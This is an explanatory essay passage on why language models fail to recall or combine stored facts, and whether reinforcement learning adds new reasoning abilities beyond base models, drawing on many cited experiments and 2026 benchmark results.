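Putting the date in the prompt tests whether the fact is missing. If the model still fails, at least part of the problem is how it uses the date. Success is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the date, stored it but been unable to recall it, or been able to recall it but not use it without writing it down.

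Asking the model to pick the answer from a list tests whether it has stored a fact that it can't recall. Calderon and colleagues asked each multiple-choice question eight times, with the right answer twice in each of four positions. A model that always chooses the same position gets two out of eight, and random guessing gets more than half right only about 3% of the time. But a model that always picks the most famous name gets all eight right whenever that name is the answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that recognition and recall emerge at different points in training, in the same order across model families and sizes.

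One way to test whether a model fails to combine steps is to ask it about each step alone and then about the whole task. But a model can do a step correctly alone and still get it wrong within a longer task, which was the weakness of the test with 118 one-digit operations. So it helps to also test each step within the task, by giving the model a correct record of everything before that step.

Writing out the full procedure in the prompt tests whether the model lacked it. If the model improves, the instructions may have taught it the procedure or only led it to write down steps it already knew. A prompt that asks for steps without describing them helps distinguish these explanations. If the model doesn't improve, it may know the procedure but make mistakes carrying it out, as probably happened with the Tower of Hanoi.

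### Storing a fact and extracting it

Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by controlling everything the model reads. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li did so in 2023, in two early instalments of *Physics of Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, including Anya. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. So the models had practised answering such questions but had seen the test answers only in biographies.

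With one biography per person, the models could reproduce the facts with over 99% accuracy but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, worded differently and with the sentences in random order, they answered 96.6% correctly. Repeating the single biographies did not have the same effect, since a larger model still failed after going through them 1,350 times.

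To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained classifiers to predict each fact from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. With one biography per person, the classifier for the employer was right only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, when its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had connected the employer with all the text before it instead of with Anya's name, and a question contains only the name. With five varied biographies, the classifiers could predict nearly all six facts before the biography stated any of them.

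Training on varied biographies of some people also improved the model's answers about people who had only one biography. This fits Jang and colleagues' finding that a model can learn how to retrieve facts before it learns the facts.

### Classifying and comparing

For the next experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li used models that had stored the biographies well. With enough fine-tuning on direct questions, these models could give nearly all birth months and 98% of majors, so missing facts could explain very few errors. Some questions were about birth months and others were about majors, each of which had an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99. The models trained on questions about 50,000 people and answered questions about the other 50,000. They either answered at once or first wrote down the relevant facts, such as "Communications; Music".

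| Question | Guessing | Answer at once | Facts written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Is one birth month later than the other? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Is one major luckier than the other? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| How much luckier is it? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

Practice at writing out the facts did not help the models when they had to answer without writing them first. They scored only 55.0% on the question of which major is luckier. Adding dots before the answer made no noticeable difference. Even a larger model trained on 2.5 million examples did hardly better than guessing.

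Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can't efficiently learn even a single step of this kind without a chain of thought. The results for months are better. A model reached 95.3% accuracy on new people, so models can learn to combine the two steps in one pass, but they learn slowly. After training on 10,000 people, a model was only 75.9% accurate, although there are only twelve months to sort into odd and even.

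They also recorded how often the models wrote the right facts, which shows where the remaining errors came from. After training on 10,000 people, the model wrote the right month 91.0% of the time. If it always judged a correct month correctly and otherwise guessed, its accuracy would be

0.910 + 0.090 × 0.5 = 95.5%,

close to the actual 94.2%. Nearly all the errors were therefore recall failures. On the question of how much luckier one major is, the model wrote each major correctly 82.5% of the time, so it should have had both right in about 68% of cases. But it gave the right answer in only 21.6%, so most of its errors came after it had recalled the majors. It had not yet learned the scores or how to use them. After training on 50,000 people, this gap had disappeared.

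### Why written steps don't help with reverse search

In a reverse search, the model has to name the person who fits certain facts, such as being born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton. The models almost never succeeded with any prompt, even when they were given all six facts and asked only for a first name.

Written steps help with classification and comparison because the model has learned to go from Anya's name to October, and from October to "even". A reverse search requires going from the facts to the name, which the model never learned to do because every biography began with the name. It therefore has no first step to write down. It could list possible names and check each one, but the data allow 400 × 400 × 1,000 = 160 million combinations of first, middle and last names.

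A chain of thought can help a model recall a fact if the model knows another way to reach it. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could give the next sentence in *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time, but the previous one only 0.8% of the time. Yet it could find the verse before a given Bible verse by writing the given verse's number, subtracting 1 and recalling the verse with that number. This works because many texts print Bible verses with their numbers.

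Changing the training data can let a model recall a name from facts about the person. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each biography both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within each name in their normal order. Given all six facts, the models produced the right full name 99.0% of the time, up from 0%. Given only a birth date, they still scored 0%, though a perfect search would have scored about 50%, since some people share a birth date. In a reversed biography the name comes after all the facts, so the model connects it with all of them together and not with each one.

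The same models answered correctly only 0.3% of the time when the question asked for just the last name. They had to write the first and middle names before the last. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li's models could often give a full birth date but not the year alone. Even a few words of an answer can therefore act as a chain of thought. Reverse training helped much less on ordinary text, where it raised a model's success at naming a celebrity, given a parent's name, from 0.9% to 3.6%.

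### Tests on later models

GPT-4 had similar trouble with comparisons in 2023. It correctly recalled the birth dates of the celebrities in the test 99% of the time, but when it compared two people without writing the dates, it was right only 71.1% of the time for those born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the training data contained fewer examples from those years, but a narrower range also brings the dates closer together, which makes them harder to compare.

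In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on ten newer open-weight models. They asked, for example, which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for each river's length. The models would have made fewer mistakes if they had compared the numbers they gave. Their choices also depended on which item came first and which was more famous. The smallest Qwen3 model was about twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose.

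Thinking before answering raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points but did not remove the contradictions. In many traces, the model seemed to settle on an answer before it recalled any numbers, and in some, the numbers differed from those it gave when asked directly. The models in the biography experiments had been trained to write the relevant facts first, but a general request to think doesn't guarantee that a model will do so.

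*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) helps explain why a model may recall a fact but fail to use it. Mehri and Schütze gave each continent a random label, such as "crab" for Europe, and fine-tuned eleven models on the labels of some places without mentioning continents. A model that had learned "crab" for Paris should then give "crab" for Munich, because both are in Europe. Across 70 such relations, success was more closely related to how easily a simple classifier could read the original facts from the model's internal state at the place's name than to how well the model recalled them. Within each model, this readability had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with success. The correlation remained strong after the researchers controlled for recall and for how common the names were, but it doesn't prove that readability causes success.

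Models also often fail to combine facts they learned through fine-tuning. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught six models new biomedical and academic facts. The models recalled over 97% of the facts but answered only 5 to 18% of questions that required combining two of them. Copying the model's representation of the starting item from one layer to another raised accuracy to between 18 and 54%. These last figures use the most effective choice of layers, so they are an upper limit. But copying adds no information, so in many of the failed cases the model must already have contained the information it needed.

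### The same information in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. In one test, the training statements named a fictional celebrity and then described them, and the model had to identify the celebrity from the description. Its accuracy was nearly perfect with all the training statements in the prompt, but close to zero after fine-tuning on them. The fine-tuned model did worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four names because it always preferred names it had been trained to produce after a description.

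That result also shows a weakness of recognition tests. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the four names, but they didn't list the names in the prompt. The model therefore couldn't start from each name, as the models tested by Calderon and colleagues could. Because of differences like this, two multiple-choice tests of the same fact can give different results.

Putting the facts in the prompt also worked much better than fine-tuning for logical inferences, such as concluding from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. This advantage was smaller for reversals with nonsense words, and a smaller Gemini model did better on some inferences after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of related knowledge.

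The best remedy combined the two methods. Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw inferences from the statements in its prompt, then added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model often did better than the one with the original information in its prompt. *Latent learning* (2025) instead suggests storing past experiences outside the weights and retrieving them when needed.

Lampinen and colleagues also ran a small test with an invented procedure. Its rules turn sin(x) × 35ˣ into 35ˣ × sin(x) + meep(x) × x³⁵, for example. With only a few examples, putting them in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on them, and the model did about as well on new combinations of rules as on familiar ones. This is some evidence that a prompt can teach a procedure. However, adding more examples hardly helped, and the score measured how much the output overlapped with the correct answer.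 A model could score fairly well without applying all the rules, because the first term of the answer above is just the question with its two factors swapped.

### Access and operations

A model hits a recall limit when it can't access content that is already in its weights. It hits a prompting limit when prompting can't get it to perform the operation a task needs, whether the content is in its weights or in the prompt. A Blocksworld prompt states where every block is, so a missing fact about the blocks can't explain GPT-4's failures. But if a model can't produce Anya's birth month, explaining even numbers won't help it tell whether that month is even.

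Jang and colleagues came close to changing only a model's access to the facts it had stored. One of their models had learned a set of capitals but scored 0% when the request had an unfamiliar format. They calculated how the network's internal numbers just before the answer differed between a format that worked and one that didn't. Adding this difference raised accuracy to 92.1%. A difference calculated from requests for birth years raised accuracy to 91.0%, although that difference can't have contained any capitals. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports a related effect, in which fine-tuning taught a model a new way to reach stored facts that also worked for subjects left out of the fine-tuning.

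### One wrong answer, step by step

A model's answer that Anya was not born in an even month could be a guess, which would be right half the time. Each test should therefore cover several people. With ten people, the chance of guessing correctly for all of them is 1 in 1,024.

1. Put Anya's birth date in the prompt and repeat the question. If the model is still wrong, ask whether October is an even month. If it gets that wrong too, explain that the months are numbered from 1 to 12 and that even numbers are divisible by 2. If the explanation works where a plain request for steps did not, the model probably lacked the procedure.
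2. If the date in the prompt fixed the error, remove it and ask when Anya was born. If the model answers correctly, it has both steps but didn't combine them. It should succeed if it writes the date first.
3. If it can't give the date, offer it four dates to choose from, or have it continue her biography from "Anya Briar Forger was born on". Success suggests that the date is in the weights and the question failed to bring it out. If the model fails here too, the date is probably missing, although some other context might still bring it out.

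| Cause | Telltale result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is missing | The model succeeds with the fact in the prompt but can't recall or recognize it without help | Supply the fact, or train the model on it |
| The model doesn't recall a stored fact | It fails a direct question but recognizes the fact or completes a familiar text | Reword the question, let the model write related facts, or train it on more varied text |
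| The model doesn't combine the steps | It gets each step right alone but the whole question wrong | Have it write the intermediate result |
| The model doesn't know the procedure | It fails with every fact in the prompt but succeeds with the procedure written out | Supply the procedure, or train the model on it |

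## What training adds that prompting does not

Training changes a model's weights, so its effects last, whereas a prompt affects only one conversation. Reasoning models get their long chains of thought mainly from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new abilities or only makes existing ones reliable. If the model already has the abilities, a good enough prompt or a better way of choosing tokens might bring them out without this training.

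### Rewarding traces that reach the right answer

The training usually starts from a base model, which has learned to predict text but not specifically to solve problems. As in DeepSeek's training run, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and the algorithm makes the above-average attempts more probable and the others less probable.

DeepSeek's formula gives correct attempts more weight when they are rarer. Suppose a correct attempt gets 1 point and a wrong one 0, and the model gets 2 of 8 attempts right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If the model got 7 of 8 right, each correct attempt would score only 0.38.

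If all eight attempts fail, there is no difference in reward to learn from, so the weights do not change (*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, 2025). A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 85% chance of failing all eight attempts. The method can only reinforce a solution that the model has already written at least once, which is the main reason to doubt that it can create abilities.

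The program checks only the answer, so a trace that reaches the right answer through faulty steps also gets the point. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that training on large groups still favors sound reasoning on average, provided that it leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. If 20% of traces are sound, and sound traces succeed 90% of the time and faulty ones 30%, the group average is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. After subtracting this average and dividing by the standard deviation, sound traces score about +0.97 on average and faulty ones −0.24. The condition can fail when answers don't depend on what the trace means, as with the swapped maze traces, which stayed invalid throughout reinforcement learning.

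### Counting successes over many attempts

To find out whether training added an ability, researchers need to know what the base model could already do, and a single attempt is a poor guide. They therefore use pass@k, as Gekhman and colleagues did for factual recall. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

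If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Training can improve accuracy on one attempt and lower pass@k at the same time. For example, a base model might solve each of ten problems 2% of the time, and after training solve six of them 90% of the time and the other four never. Its accuracy on one attempt would rise from 2% to 54%, but with 100 attempts at each problem it would solve only six, while the base model would solve between eight and nine on average.

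Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better than their base models on a single attempt at mathematics, programming and questions about images. The base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

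Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models, and that training only makes some of it more likely. But distillation, which trains a model on traces written by a stronger model, raised pass@k well above the base model's. They think distillation can therefore add new reasoning patterns from the stronger model.

Part of their evidence is that the base model gives a high average probability to each token in the trained model's solutions. They measured this on only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model. A high average per token also doesn't mean that the whole solution is likely. If each of 1,000 tokens has a probability of 0.95, the whole solution has a probability of about 1 in 10²². At 0.90 per token, it is about 1 in 10⁴⁶.

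*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares models that carry out tasks on a computer before and after reinforcement learning. The base model gave the trained model's individual actions about the same probability as its own. But the trained model gave its complete successful runs a probability roughly 10⁹⁹ times as high as the base model did. This ratio exaggerates the difference in ability, because the base model might also succeed by writing different text.

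### Lucky guesses and rare successes

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so 1,024 independent guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. At large *k*, a problem can therefore count as solved under pass@k even if the model cannot solve it.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the traces for the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 solved problems had at least one correct trace, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. The base model also overtook the trained model in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Luck can't explain the whole pattern, though the hand checks covered few problems.

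Wen and colleagues instead counted an attempt only if both the trace and the answer were correct. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion weights scored higher than its base model at every *k* up to 1,024. A smaller language model judged the traces, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. Because the smaller model had to reject incomplete traces as well as wrong ones, part of the trained model's lead may come from writing out its solutions more fully.

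A test with a limited number of attempts can also miss a rare ability. A solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of appearing in 256. With enough attempts, though, a language model would eventually write any solution, because it gives every possible token at least a tiny probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their base models succeeded within realistic numbers of attempts. The dispute is therefore about how probable a solution was before training. Raising that probability from one in a million to nine in ten gives users what is in effect a new ability, even though the solution was already possible.

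### Getting a trained model's results without training

If training mainly makes good solutions more probable, a different way of choosing tokens might do the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with power sampling, which raises the probability of every complete text to a power, such as the fourth, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose one opening leads to a single text with a probability of 0.4, and another leads to three texts with a probability of 0.2 each. Ordinary sampling produces the second opening 60% of the time. Power sampling with an exponent of 4 weights the openings by 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048, so it produces the first opening 84% of the time. The usual low-temperature method, which sharpens the choice of each token separately, weights them by 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, so it favours the second opening even more than ordinary sampling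 does. Power sampling therefore reduces the chance of picking an opening that has a high total probability but leads only to improbable texts.

No program can list every possible text, so the method starts with a draft and repeatedly rewrites it from a random point onwards. It keeps or rejects each new version according to the probabilities, without checking whether the answer is correct. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it raised the accuracy of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% that reinforcement learning achieved. Low-temperature sampling alone reached 69.0%, so most of the improvement came from avoiding unlikely tokens. The method used about 8.8 times as many tokens as a single ordinary answer, though *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and about as accurate.

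Power sampling did not work on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning had raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on these problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. A variant of power sampling scored 9.8%, and the original method brought no consistent gain over ordinary sampling. Favouring probable texts helps if the right solution is among them, but on hard problems the most probable solutions are usually wrong.

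Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Each substitution affected everything the base model wrote afterwards, and its answers became almost twice as long.

Something like a prompt can produce part of this gain. The trained model consistently began with the word "Alright". When the base model was made to begin with the same word and then wrote the rest itself, its accuracy rose to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. The trained model's later word choices were harder to imitate. It wrote "Wait" an average of 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but a rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of position lowered accuracy to 4.5%. In a sample of successful answers, three-quarters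 of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, which a simple instruction is unlikely to reproduce.

The next table shows pass@k on the same problems in a separate, larger run.

| Model | *k* = 1 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Base model with 4% of tokens replaced | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

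The base model catches up with the trained one at 256 attempts, as in the work of Yue and colleagues. But combining the two models solves more problems than the trained model alone, and apparently more than the base model alone, although chance could explain the lead over the base model. The trained model's choices are evidently more useful than its own pass@k shows, because its loss of variety lowers that score. Zhang and colleagues did not get the same benefit when they mixed whole answers from the two models.

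In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), the base model wrote every token while the trained model guided its reasoning. The researchers identified 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step for each model, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each kind, they found a set of numbers that, when added to the base model's internal state, makes it more likely to write such a step. Whenever the two models disagreed about the next token, the researchers used the trained model's internal state to choose which set to add.

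This steering recovered about 76% of the gain for four models trained by reinforcement learning, though it affected only 5 to 12% of tokens. Steering towards a random kind of step recovered only 20 to 28% in the two models tested, so the choice of step mattered. For models that had learned at least partly by imitating other models' traces, the method recovered only about 11%. The difference also appeared between models with the same base and similar final accuracy. On MATH500, the method recovered 60% of the gain for a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, but 15% for a distilled one. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while imitation can teach it new ones.

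However, two models can share an internal direction without sharing the ability related to it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found very similar directions related to backtracking in a base model and its reasoning version. Adding either direction made the reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model.

These experiments show that a base model can carry out many of the right steps once something else has chosen them, but they don't show how it could choose them itself. Zhang and colleagues had to run the trained model at every token, and Venhoff and colleagues used it to decide when to steer the base model. If solving hard problems depends mostly on choosing the right steps, then making that choice is a large part of the ability to reason.

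### Gains beyond the base model

The clearest evidence that training can add a new ability comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted an old puzzle game about sorting robots by the colours on a tape, and invented a programming language for its solutions, so no pretraining text could contain programs in that language. On one type of puzzle, Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test problems, with 128 attempts at each. Its average chance of success was therefore very probably below about 1 in 4,000.

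Reinforcement learning that rewarded only fully correct programs failed because the model produced none to reward. Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for each test that a program passed. This alone left the share of fully correct programs below 0.01%, but it brought the model close enough to succeed occasionally. They then switched back to rewarding only fully correct programs. For about 450 training steps, the model still succeeded less than 1% of the time. Its success rate then rose suddenly, and it eventually solved every test problem.

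The model could only have known the new language from its prompt, which evidently wasn't enough for it to write working programs. Training enabled it to do so, though the partial credit supplied more information than a simple check of the answer would have. Adding easier problems to the training data can serve the same purpose as partial credit. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, this let a model learn harder tasks that it had never solved. But *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that some problems remain unlearned even when the model produces correct attempts and gets the reward.

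Training also produces gains on tasks with several turns, and these gains remain when models get more attempts. Zhu and colleagues trained models that could act, see the result and act again, for example by running a program and correcting it. The trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts, *k*, increased. When only a few turns were allowed, the lead shrank, and on some tasks the base models did better.

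When both versions of Qwen3-4B had to choose a single action in the same situation, the trained version chose the better one in only 46.8% of cases in programming and 42.8% in a grid game. After a deliberately inserted mistake, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The training had mainly taught the model to recover from errors. This matters a great deal in long tasks because, as Sinha and colleagues found, a model's earlier mistakes make further ones more likely.

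Reinforcement learning depends heavily on what a model has learned before it starts. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, created arithmetic problems that a model could solve in two ways. Working forwards suits problems that give the starting number, and working backwards suits those that give the result. They first trained copies of a small model on worked solutions to problems of two to five steps, and then used reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps:

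| Methods in the worked solutions | Accuracy before, on shorter problems | Accuracy after, on longer problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backwards only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Both, chosen at random | about 80% | at least 95% |

The model that knew both methods quickly learned which one suited each problem. The others got better at the method they knew but never discovered the missing one. This supports the view that reinforcement learning selects and improves existing methods. However, the experiment tested one small model on one kind of problem, and gave it no partial credit like that which let Sun and colleagues get past complete failure.

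In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills improved each skill, but the models usually failed on problems that required two together. Their scores stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, and recommends prioritizing such tasks instead of relying only on single-skill training. Similarly, on two-hop questions, models had to see facts together before they could combine them without writing steps.

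The two sides of the dispute therefore mean partly different things by "a new ability". Little evidence suggests that training on checkable answers alone produces kinds of reasoning step that a base model never uses, but good evidence suggests that training with partial credit or several turns can produce reliable success where the base model fails in any realistic number of attempts. Wen and colleagues also point out that most of this research uses models with at most 32 billion weights, because the training is expensive. The negative results are therefore weak evidence about what much larger training runs can do.

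### Open mathematical problems and ARC-AGI-3

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

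The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure, which used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The exceptions include a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

A procedure that stays the same from number theory to fluid equations can't contain the method for solving each problem. OpenAI has not published the prompts, but even a long one could have given only general advice. By contrast, GPT-4 did well in the 2024 Blocksworld experiments only when the demonstrations showed how to build a stack. The new model's mathematical ability must therefore come from its weights and the amount of computation it can do before it answers, not from elaborate prompts. The results don't show how much of this ability is due to reinforcement learning, because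 models of different generations also differ in their pretraining.

Meta's results from the same period also needed no special research system. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark model, used through an ordinary chat window, helped mathematicians write six papers that solve five open problems. This is weaker evidence about prompting because the mathematicians may have contributed important ideas in their messages.

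The setup around a trained model still affects how much of its ability appears. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a model must learn how unfamiliar environments work by acting in them. When the test came out in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%, while people could solve every environment, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results verified by ARC Prize and quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

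The rise from under 1% to 70.3% came with newer models, so most of the improvement is due to changes in the models. But a different setup raised the same model's score by almost 30 points. A test setup can determine what the model sees, how many turns it has and how much of its earlier work it can still read. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, trained models lost most or all of their advantage when they had too few turns to correct their mistakes.
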